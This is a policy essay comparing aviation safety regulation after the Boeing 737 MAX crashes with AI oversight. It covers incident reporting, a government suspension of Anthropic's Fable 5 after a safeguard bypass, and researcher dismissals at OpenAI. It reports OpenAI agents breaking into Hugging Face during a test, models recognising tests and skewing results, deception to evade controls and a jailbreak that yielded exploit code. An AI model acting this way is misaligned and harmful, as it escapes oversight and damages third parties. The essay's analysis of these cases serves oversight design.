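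Measures to prevent leaks could remove this advantage. One proposal in the talks that Reuters described would bar people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic already keeps METR's embedded team apart from METR staff who work with the company on other projects. The FAA also handles competing manufacturers' secrets, but its staff are government employees who are legally required to protect those secrets, so the agency can apply what it learns from an Airbus problem to a Boeing design. A public testing body could do the same for AI if several developers gave it comparable access.

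The public learned the details of the FAA's internal dispute over the MAX's rudder cable only after two crashes and a congressional investigation. An evaluator at Anthropic could publish a similar objection while the company was still deciding what to do, and the objection might then reach someone with authority. In Europe, a panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission can respond with its own evaluation. METR would still have no power over the release, but the panel could use METR's report as evidence for an alert, and the Commission could then ask Anthropic for the passages that METR had to remove.

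## Crashes, diffuse harms and the power to withdraw a product

Regulators sometimes approve a dangerous aircraft, and evaluators will sometimes miss dangers in an AI model. How much harm follows depends on how soon someone notices the mistake and whether anyone can take the product out of use.

The aviation safety system is very good at detecting safety problems, but regulators were slower to act on the Boeing 737 MAX, which kept flying after the FAA's own engineers had forecast more crashes.

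### Why aviation learns from crashes

An airline cannot overlook a crash, and everyone soon knows which design was involved. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating crashes. It defines an accident, roughly, as an event that kills or seriously injures someone in the operation of an aircraft, badly damages the aircraft or leaves it missing. Because countries share this definition, they can count accidents and compare accident rates between designs.

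The country where the crash happened leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can take part. Under Annex 13, the investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, so investigators leave blame and liability to courts and prosecutors. In the United States, someone suing an airline cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence, which gives a mechanic who made a mistake a little less reason to hide it.

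Investigators also start with good records. A flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements, including speed, altitude and the position of the controls. Divers recovered Lion Air flight 610's recorder three days after the crash, and its data showed that the two angle-of-attack sensors had disagreed by about 20 degrees. Every other MAX had the same software, so the findings from one aircraft applied to all of them.

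A full investigation is slow, however. The Indonesian authorities published their final report on the Lion Air crash almost a year after it happened. In the meantime, the FAA used a calculation to decide what to do with the rest of the fleet.

### The FAA's forecast of 15 more crashes

The FAA calls its method the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. The *TARAM Handbook* lists inputs including how often a fault occurs, the probability that it then leads to an accident, the number of people on board and the share of them killed. Multiplying them gives the expected number of deaths.

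On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff applied the method to MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* gives the main inputs. The FAA expected a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a life of 30 years. It assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake, and that a crash would kill everyone on board plus five bystanders for every 100 occupants.

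The FAA's risk assessment estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths if Boeing never fixed the 737 MAX's software, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. These figures imply about 1,540 false activations over the life of the fleet and about 180 people on each aircraft that crashed.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying. This looks indefensible next to a forecast of 15 crashes, but most of those crashes lay far in the future, when the fleet would be much larger. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Spread evenly, the forecast comes to:

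15.4 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.000107 crashes per aircraft per year

About 350 aircraft, flying for the eight months until July, would then be expected to have 350 × 8/12 × 0.000107 ≈ 0.025 crashes, or roughly a 1 in 40 chance of one. This simplifies the FAA's method, but it shows how a competent official could read the forecast and conclude that there was time to fix MCAS. FlightGlobal reported that Steve Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator in 2019, told CNBC the analysis was meant to decide how quickly Boeing had to make the fix.

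The 1 in 40 estimate depends entirely on the assumption that one crew in 100 would fail. If one in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July would be about one in four. The FAA had little evidence for the one in 100 figure, though it was presumably more confident because it had already sent pilots its emergency directive. Two Lion Air crews had faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. The FAA also had not seen the 2012 simulator test in which Boeing's own pilot responded too slowly.

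Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he once chose such a figure for a different aircraft fault. He asked several FAA pilots how often crews would respond wrongly, got wildly different answers, and settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable average. He said the method takes something qualitative "and makes it look quantitative".

Boeing later defended itself by pointing out that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's. Hearing records published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) show that Boeing's safety review board had also upgraded the problem to an aircraft safety issue, because mistaken responses by crews made a catastrophe more likely than the board's limit allowed. But this agreement is weak support for Boeing's defence if both analyses overestimated how well pilots would respond.

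In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". On 10 March, less than five months after that crash, a second MAX crashed, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes.

A panel of the National Academies of Sciences later reviewed the method at Congress's request and made 13 recommendations, including better data on crew behaviour and independent review of important estimates. The FAA refused to discuss the MAX forecast with the panel. It also had only one recognised expert in the method, according to Inquirer News' *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports*.

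The forecast had faults, but it was specific enough to criticise. Anyone who saw it could find the weak assumption, change it and recalculate the result. AI developers rarely publish comparable forecasts for the most serious risks, mainly because they lack most of the inputs they would need.

### Trying the same calculation on AI

Which inputs are missing depends on the kind of harm. A chatbot's wrong answers about drug doses are fairly similar to an aircraft fault, but its help with a biological weapon is not.

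| Input | 737 MAX, December 2018 | Wrong answers about drug doses | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 4,800 aircraft for 30 years | Number of such questions, which the developer could count | Number of people who want to make one, which nobody knows |
| How often the fault occurs | Estimated from experience with sensors | Measurable with large tests | Depends on how hard attackers try to get past the safeguards |
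| Chance that it leads to harm | 1 in 100, a judgement | Researchers could study how many users act on the answer | Depends on whether the attacker would have failed without the model |
| Deaths per event | About 190 | Usually one at most | Anywhere from none to millions |

#### Small effects on many people

Some harms are diffuse, meaning that a model slightly affects a very large number of people. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and some cause of death normally kills 10 in every 100,000 of them a year, or 10,000 people. If the chatbot raises that risk by 2%, it causes 200 extra deaths a year, more than the Lion Air crash caused. An investigator who examined any one of the 10,200 deaths could not tell whether the chatbot had caused it. The total would not help much either, because death rates often change by 2% for other reasons.

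OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them.

Medicine has more experience with diffuse harms than aviation does. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004. The decisive evidence was a trial of about 2,600 patients, in which 46 people taking the drug had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on a placebo. No single heart attack could have revealed the risk, because people also have heart attacks without the drug. An AI developer could run similar comparisons by giving a new version to a random group of users. But the developer sees only what people type, so it would need other data to learn what happened to them afterwards.

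#### Harm through another person

Other harms are indirect, because a person uses the model to cause them. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing himself and injuring several people. Police said he had used ChatGPT to ask about explosives. OpenAI said the model had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings.

The explosion was as visible as a plane crash, and the police had a record of his questions, but they could not tell from it whether he would have managed without the answers. When MCAS pushed an aircraft's nose down, investigators did not have to ask whether the same thing would have happened without it.

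#### Harm with no past cases

The harms that worry AI developers most, such as someone using a model to cause a pandemic, have never happened, so there is no rate to calculate. The absence of cases is also weak evidence of safety. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Under the statistical rule of three, which sets the upper bound on a rate at three divided by the number of trials, four years without a catastrophe is compatible with one every 16 months. Even that bound is too low for today's models, because most of those years passed with weaker ones.

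### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

Researchers can partly make up for a lack of real cases by experimenting on the steps that could lead to one. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the most careful experiment of this kind. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic material. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models.

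Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks. After pooling these, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

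Too few people finished for the trial to settle the matter. It would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Doubling a novice's chances might well count as "significant" help under a developer's threshold.

The trial gave some useful evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. But such evidence starts to lose its value as soon as a stronger model comes out, and developers had replaced those models by the time the results appeared in early 2026. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026.

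### When AI incidents do look like crashes

Some AI harms are specific enough to investigate, and these fit the aviation model quite well. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, had a date, a victim and a cause, and outside researchers published an account of it within weeks.

AI incidents can leave better records than plane crashes. A cockpit recorder captures what pilots say, but an AI developer's logs can contain every command an agent gave and pages of its written reasoning. Investigators can also run a copy of the model a hundred times from the same starting point to see how often it does the same thing. Aviation investigators can put other crews in a simulator, as they did after the MAX crashes, but they cannot repeat the flight with the same pilots.

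These advantages depend on the developer. The law requires an airliner to carry recorders, and official investigators take control of them after a crash. An AI developer decides which logs to keep, for how long and who may read them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company began keeping customers' data for 30 days with that model so that it could study attempts to get past the safeguards. If an attack came to light after two months, its transcript might already have been deleted. A model's written reasoning can also be an unreliable guide to why it did something, whereas a flight recorder's measurement of a control surface's position is usually correct.

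Hacking is also unusually easy to investigate because the victim has its own logs and a reason to look at them, whereas someone who gets slightly worse advice for a year has no logs and no reason to check. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that investigators can handle one kind of AI harm, but it would be a mistake to treat the harms they can see as representative of the rest.

### Duties to report

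The holder of an American type certificate generally has 24 hours to tell the FAA about certain serious failures, such as a fire or an engine breaking apart. Pilots and mechanics can also report problems confidentially to a system run by NASA, which receives about 100,000 reports a year. Many of these reports describe mistakes that hurt nobody, and they are valuable because such mistakes are far more common than crashes.

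Boeing kept quiet about a known defect on the 737 MAX. An alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but in August 2017 Boeing discovered that it worked only on the fewer than 20% of aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display. The company decided that the defect did not affect safety and, with the agreement of one of its unit members, put off the repair until 2020. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not tell the FAA, the airlines or the pilots, and had delivered about 200 aircraft with the defect by the time of the Lion Air crash. The FAA later said that the alert had to work because it was part of the approved design.

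California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve injury or a catastrophe, such as a loss of control that hurts someone. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

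The Hugging Face attack may not meet that definition, because it injured nobody and happened during a test, although not a test of deception. An aviation regulator would want to hear about such an event so that it could act before anyone died. SB 53 also keeps the reports confidential and provides for an anonymised annual summary from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but engineers at other companies will learn less from a summary than airlines learn from a full accident report.

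From January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. In the EU, developers that have signed the code of practice must send the authorities a first report within two days if a model contributes to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious security breach, within 10 days for a death and within 15 days for other serious harm. These deadlines are reasonable, but they start only when the developer knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, and this may never happen with diffuse harms.

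No American law has yet assigned an independent body to investigate serious AI incidents and publish its findings. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack did so at OpenAI's invitation and on agreed terms.

### Grounding the MAX

After the second crash, China grounded the MAX almost immediately, and Britain, France, Germany, Australia and many others had followed by 12 March. That evening, the FAA said it had found no basis to order the aircraft grounded. Boeing called the next morning with new evidence. Satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths, and a part from the wreckage indicated that the flaps had been up, which is when MCAS can operate. The FAA grounded the aircraft at 3 p.m. on 13 March.

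The FAA's caution was consistent with how it normally works. A later Department of Transportation review found that the agency had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. But the FAA already had its December forecast, and a new design had crashed twice. It still insisted on evidence that the crashes had matching causes, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to ground the aircraft, whereas before certification the manufacturer bears that burden.

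The 737 MAX's return to service was slow and unusually public. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) describes how the agency worked with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and independent panels to identify seven safety issues connected with the crashes. The agency published its proposed requirements for comment in August 2020. The final order, in November 2020, required new flight-control software that compares both sensors, a working disagreement alert, wiring changes, revised pilot procedures and a test flight for each stored aircraft. The FAA (2022) also set out its conclusions on each issue and its responses to outside investigators.

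Withdrawing the aircraft also gave people time to find other faults. Bundles of wires were too close together in about 12 places, and in rare circumstances a short circuit could have caused the pilots to lose control of the stabiliser. Boeing wanted to leave the wiring as it was, but the FAA refused. Boeing also found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the undelivered aircraft it inspected. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, far longer than fixing the software alone would have taken.

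### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The closest AI equivalent followed Anthropic's release of two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

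#### An export law used for a recall

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the order's most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it is not known to have used one before to block a product for every foreigner in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

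Export control law was a poor fit for the problem. It restricts who may use a product, but the government was worried that the safeguards did not work. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 with the same weakness. The models became unavailable worldwide only because the company could not apply the order as written.

#### What the evidence was

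The letter did not explain the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work. It said that if regulators recalled models for flaws this narrow, nobody could release a new model. It also repeated that it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

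The comparison with other models is a strong argument that this finding did little harm, but a less convincing reason to ignore it. By Anthropic's own account, the model underneath Fable 5 was better at hacking than any other, so its safeguards mattered more. A harmless bypass may also be a first step towards a serious one. Anthropic was again judging its own product. It reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but the government had not set out its own technical case.

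The secrecy made it hard to rule out other motives. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers therefore saw the order as punishment. Others thought that a company which advertised its model as too dangerous for general release had little reason to object when officials believed it. Both explanations fit the known facts, and a published finding would have helped people choose between them.

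#### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these included more than 100 companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, share information about serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.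 Nobody published a list of conditions, so outsiders cannot tell which of these promises the government required, or what another company would have to do in the same position.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's proposal has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion. The scale could eventually do for jailbreaks what the FAA's severity classes do for system failures, although so far companies are writing it for their own products.

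The FAA had a demanding public standard but waited too long to apply it, while the Commerce Department acted quickly on a standard it had not made public. The FAA's mistake was far worse, because 157 people would not have died in Ethiopia if it had grounded the MAX in December 2018 based on its own forecast. A short suspension on uncertain evidence can be sensible if officials then publish their reasons and say what would end it. The FAA did both after March 2019, but the Commerce Department did not publish its reasons or say what would end the withdrawal it ordered.

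### Switching off a server and recalling a file

Anthropic withdrew its models from users worldwide within hours because they ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. When the FAA grounded the MAX, 59 airlines had 387 of the planes, and only 74 of those were at U.S. airlines. The FAA's order covered those 74 and any others in U.S. territory, so a worldwide grounding required decisions by dozens of governments.

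Withdrawing a model quickly can still disrupt the businesses that use it. Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that their internal tools might call the suspended models automatically, and that switching to another model could require new checks. Most of Anthropic's customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. The more that hospitals, banks and power companies build around one model, the harder it will be for an official to turn it off, however easy that is technically. Withdrawing a model also does not retract instructions it has already given.

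None of this applies to a model whose weights are public. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online. Meta could ask websites to remove them, but it could not delete the copies on people's own computers. Anyone with a copy can also train away its safeguards, and the developer has no logs of what they do with it. An airline could not secretly keep flying a grounded 737, because the plane needs airports, fuel and air traffic control, but a person can secretly run a small model at home.

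Anthropic's list of models that could reproduce the Fable 5 demonstration included Kimi K2.7, from a family whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes. The Commerce Department could remove Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, but an ability that had helped to trigger the order remained available in published weights that no government could recall. Any decision that would stop the use of such a model as effectively as a grounding stops flights has to come before its weights are published.

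## The 737 MAX lessons tested one by one

To apply the lessons of the MAX, a government could protect the staff who check designs, make manufacturers disclose more, review the whole aircraft at once, stop relying on pilots to react within seconds, or take decisions back from the company. The US Congress did some of each in 2020 with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which includes sections on disclosure, the limits of delegation and the treatment of unit members (the staff who check designs). These remedies depend on different features of aviation, so some suit AI much better than others.

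### Pressure on the people who check

In November 2016, while certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees who made findings for the FAA. More than 520 members of its ODA unit took part. Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four in five of those who had felt pressure had felt it more than once. A whistleblower gave the results to Congress, and the House Transportation Committee reported them in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

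In their comments, respondents named fairly ordinary causes, such as heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about being both an FAA representative and a Boeing specialist. The survey measured what people felt, so it cannot show how many findings were wrong. When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39%, he replied that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report pressure, which is not reassuring if many of them were afraid to do so.

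Much of the pressure came from competition with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX's senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which the head of the programme called an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of retesting on the aircraft's electronics to save money. The following year, managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed reading to check against the measured one, because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training for pilots.

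Production staff felt the pressure too. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant about putting his own family on a Boeing aeroplane. When they met, Pierson said that the military would halt production over such problems. By his account, the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Pierson retired that August. In February 2019, less than three weeks before the second crash, he wrote to every member of Boeing's board, and none of them answered. His experience is evidence of how Boeing treated warnings, but the committee found no evidence that factory mistakes contributed to either crash.

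Government assessors had similar complaints. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff from February 2020, 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report safety issues, and 49% believed that safety concerns would go unaddressed. The questions differed from Boeing's, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but assessors who work for the government evidently face pressure too.

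The 2020 Act bans supervisors at companies that build airliners from interfering with unit members, and the US Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* sets civil penalties for violations. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, the law also created confidential reporting channels at the FAA and whistleblower protections for manufacturers' employees. Even before the Act, the FAA had sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

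The ban is narrower than it sounds, because the US Code limits interference to two things. One is "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that seems intended to influence a unit member improperly. The other is giving a member other duties that conflict with the work for the FAA. The Senate Commerce Committee described an extreme case of such a conflict, in which an engineer had to test GE engines for the FAA while also preparing the same engines to pass. Schedule pressure was among the complaints in Boeing's survey, but a deadline that everyone on a programme shares doesn't count as blatant or egregious behaviour.

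#### Three dismissals at OpenAI

AI developers also compete on speed. Jan Leike, who resigned as co-leader of an OpenAI safety team in 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that his team was also short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. AI safety teams need computing power much as Boeing's engineers needed test hours. Developers do sometimes hold back a model despite competition. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions.

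On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three AI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). A week later it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company did not say what any of them had disclosed.

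*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes the researchers at length, and their accounts are very different. Korbak, OpenAI's contact for the Hugging Face investigators, says the company told him, without putting anything in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes OpenAI really fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denies leaking intellectual property. Wang warned that the remaining staff would conclude that raising concerns could get them fired.

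Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. In OpenAI's favour, its staff had been criticising it in public for weeks. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. An AI developer also has good reasons to control what its employees pass to an outside body. But OpenAI dismissed him about three weeks after that post and, if his account is right, never told him what he had done wrong.

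Aviation law would at least have left a better record. When a unit member reports interference, the company must tell the FAA what its investigation found and what it did in response, so someone outside the company learns of the complaint. By contrast, the OpenAI researchers addressed their letter to the company's own Safety and Security Committee.

The lesson about pressure applies to AI developers almost unchanged, but the protection is harder to copy. Congress could ban interference with unit members because the FAA had already defined their work, whereas no government had given Korbak a task that a law could protect. A similar rule for AI would first have to define which employees deal with outside evaluators and what they may tell them. Without those definitions, developers can treat frank conversations with evaluators as leaks, and employees can present real leaks as safety disclosures.

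### What Boeing did not pass on

Unit members were supposed to represent the FAA inside Boeing, but the House Transportation Committee documented four episodes in which they did not. Three were the plan to play down MCAS, the doubts that stayed inside the company and the broken alert. In the fourth, four unit members knew of the 2012 simulator test, and there is no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The committee acknowledged that not all of this broke FAA rules.

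That concession means stricter enforcement of the old rules would not have been enough. In December 2018 Boeing acknowledged to the FAA that it had not repeated several tests of the original MCAS after the 2016 redesign, but maintained that it had broken no regulation. The FAA began its own review of MCAS the next month and concluded in a draft that the information Boeing had shared during development met the agency's requirements. It never finished the report because the second crash intervened. The agency had not been fully open either. After the first crash, it deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft of its emergency directive to pilots.

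Prosecutors took a harsher view of Boeing's conduct and charged the company with fraud, a charge it settled in 2021. But prosecutors have to prove that somebody meant to deceive, and a fraud case usually comes after the harm. Congress addressed the gap more directly in section 105 of the 2020 Act, which deals with the disclosure of safety-critical information. A duty to disclose can apply even when nobody intended to mislead the regulator.

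American AI developers have fewer duties of this kind but are, in some respects, more forthcoming. California requires the largest developers to report on new models and to notify the state of certain serious incidents. Developers also volunteer some embarrassing findings. Anthropic admitted that its automated tests could no longer rule out a dangerous ability in Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the public learned of Boeing's hazard analysis from journalists and Congress. Still, developers choose most of the evidence that goes into their system cards.

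An AI version of section 105 would need a list of what counts as safety-critical information. Boeing's untested redesign suggests including any test result that predates the last important change to the product. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability in March, trains it further in April and releases it in May. It could truthfully publish the March results, just as Boeing could truthfully describe its tests of the first version of MCAS. The list might also include tests the developer abandoned, objections from its expert testers, and any attempt by the model to get around controls during training. An official could check whether a developer had supplied all this without deciding how safe the model was.

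A disclosure rule should require a developer to point out what has changed since the last assessment and which conclusions depend on it, not just to supply more documents. Boeing had mentioned MCAS to the FAA many times, but the officials who let Boeing remove it from the pilots' manual did not learn that the system had been redesigned until after the Lion Air crash. A developer could just as easily disclose an important change deep in a long system card, where reviewers might miss it.

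Another problem is that an AI developer may not know the facts its regulator needs. Boeing's staff knew what the FAA needed to know, such as the slow response in the simulator, but OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A model that recognises a test can also give its developer a misleading result without anyone at the company hiding anything. A duty to disclose covers only what a company knows, so this lesson carries over if regulators add a duty to find out, for example by keeping logs, running monitors during risky tests and letting outsiders search the records for things the developer missed.

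### A system reviewed in pieces

The FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail until January 2019, almost two years after it had approved the aircraft. Until then, nobody had assessed as one system the software, the single sensor it relied on, the alarms that a false reading would set off, and a surprised crew.

In August 2024 the FAA adopted *System Safety Assessments*, a rule that should make this kind of gap less likely. It requires manufacturers to assess the safety of the aircraft as a whole, considering each system both separately and in relation to the others. The FAA had written the main criteria in 1970, when aircraft systems were much less integrated. Different systems also had different rules, and a hazard could be covered by none of them.

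Most of the new rule predates the MAX, although it looks like a response to it. The FAA asked advisory groups to study the problem in the 1990s. Their recommendations conflicted, so in 2006 the FAA asked another group to reconcile them, and that group finished in May 2010. The EU adopted the resulting changes in January 2020, and the FAA took more than four years longer.

The accompanying guidance has the clearest link to the crashes. It helps carry out section 115 of the 2020 Act and addresses a 2014 National Transportation Safety Board recommendation that safety assessments of new technology identify and justify their assumptions. If the FAA had acted on that recommendation promptly, Boeing might have had to justify its assumption about pilots' reactions before the MAX carried passengers.

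#### Failures that nobody has noticed

Much of the rule concerns hidden failures, which can make an average risk misleading. Suppose a backup system has silently failed on one aircraft in 1,000, and the main system fails once in a million hours. Across the fleet, the average risk of losing both is:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This meets the target for catastrophic failures. But on an aircraft whose backup has already failed, the risk is 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the target. The FAA therefore requires manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical, and otherwise to minimise how long they can last. It exempts a manufacturer that assumes the hidden failure has already happened and shows that the design still meets the target.

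This part of the rule would not have caught MCAS, which could go wrong after a single, conspicuous failure, but it may be the most useful part for AI. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. For each monitor and filter, a developer could assume that it has been off unnoticed for a week and ask whether the remaining safeguards would still prevent serious harm. This exercise needs no failure rates, so a developer can do it even for safeguards whose reliability nobody knows how to measure.

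#### Where the whole system ends

Assessing a whole system requires deciding what belongs to it, and even in aviation this can cause disagreement. Two manufacturers' associations and the jet maker Gulfstream asked the FAA to define a hazardous failure by its effect on an aircraft's "occupants". The FAA kept "persons" because an unexpected door opening or thrust-reverser movement can also hurt people servicing the aircraft. The two sides disagreed about whose injuries counted, but both knew what was part of the aircraft.

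A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary, since its customers can connect it to almost anything. The Hugging Face attack also involved more than one agent, and a reviewer who examined only one of them might have found nothing worse than an attempt to cheat on an exercise. Reviews of AI also tend to be divided by subject. Anthropic asked SecureBio to review a single chapter of a risk report, and OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different topic. Specialists can go deeper this way, but someone then has to combine their conclusions, which the FAA failed to do with MCAS.

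The lesson carries over if the review covers one defined use of a model. Nobody can assess a model together with everything people might attach to it, but a developer can specify the number of agents, the tools, the monitors and the people on duty, and assess the model together with them. Going beyond those limits would require another assessment. This approach suits internal deployment and tests like OpenAI's, where the developer controls the conditions. It does much less about biological weapons, because most of that danger comes from people outside any limits the developer could set.

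### People as the last safeguard

Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS in about four seconds matched the figure in federal guidelines. According to the House Transportation Committee, both Boeing and the FAA were quick to blame the pilots after the first crash.

The pilots' records don't fit that explanation well. The Lion Air captain had flown 737s for over 5,100 hours and his first officer for over 4,200. The Ethiopian Airlines captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, although only 103 on the MAX, and his first officer had 207 hours on 737s. Long experience on older 737s evidently did not prepare crews for a system that few pilots had heard of before the first crash. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that designers should not expect pilots to make up for "inherent flaws" in an aircraft.

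Better information might have helped the crews. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, testified that the cockpit should have had a display showing when MCAS engaged and what it did to the aircraft's trim. A modern crew-alerting system might also have helped the pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first, but Boeing had persuaded the FAA that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

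The reforms take pilot error into account. The 2020 Act requires manufacturers to consider realistic pilot responses when they assess the safety of flight controls, AVweb reports. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act also directed the FAA to review its design requirements for controls and displays. The FAA's 2024 rule requires aircraft to give crews the information they need in time to act on it, and to have controls designed to minimise mistakes.

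#### Seven seconds a message

People who supervise AI agents may have to follow far more activity than a pilot does. OpenAI's agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files over roughly six days in July 2026. A person trying to read them all would have had about seven seconds for each, working day and night. OpenAI's staff were not trying to do this, so the incident is poor evidence of how well people could supervise agents with good tools, but it does show that a supervisor could not simply read everything at that scale.

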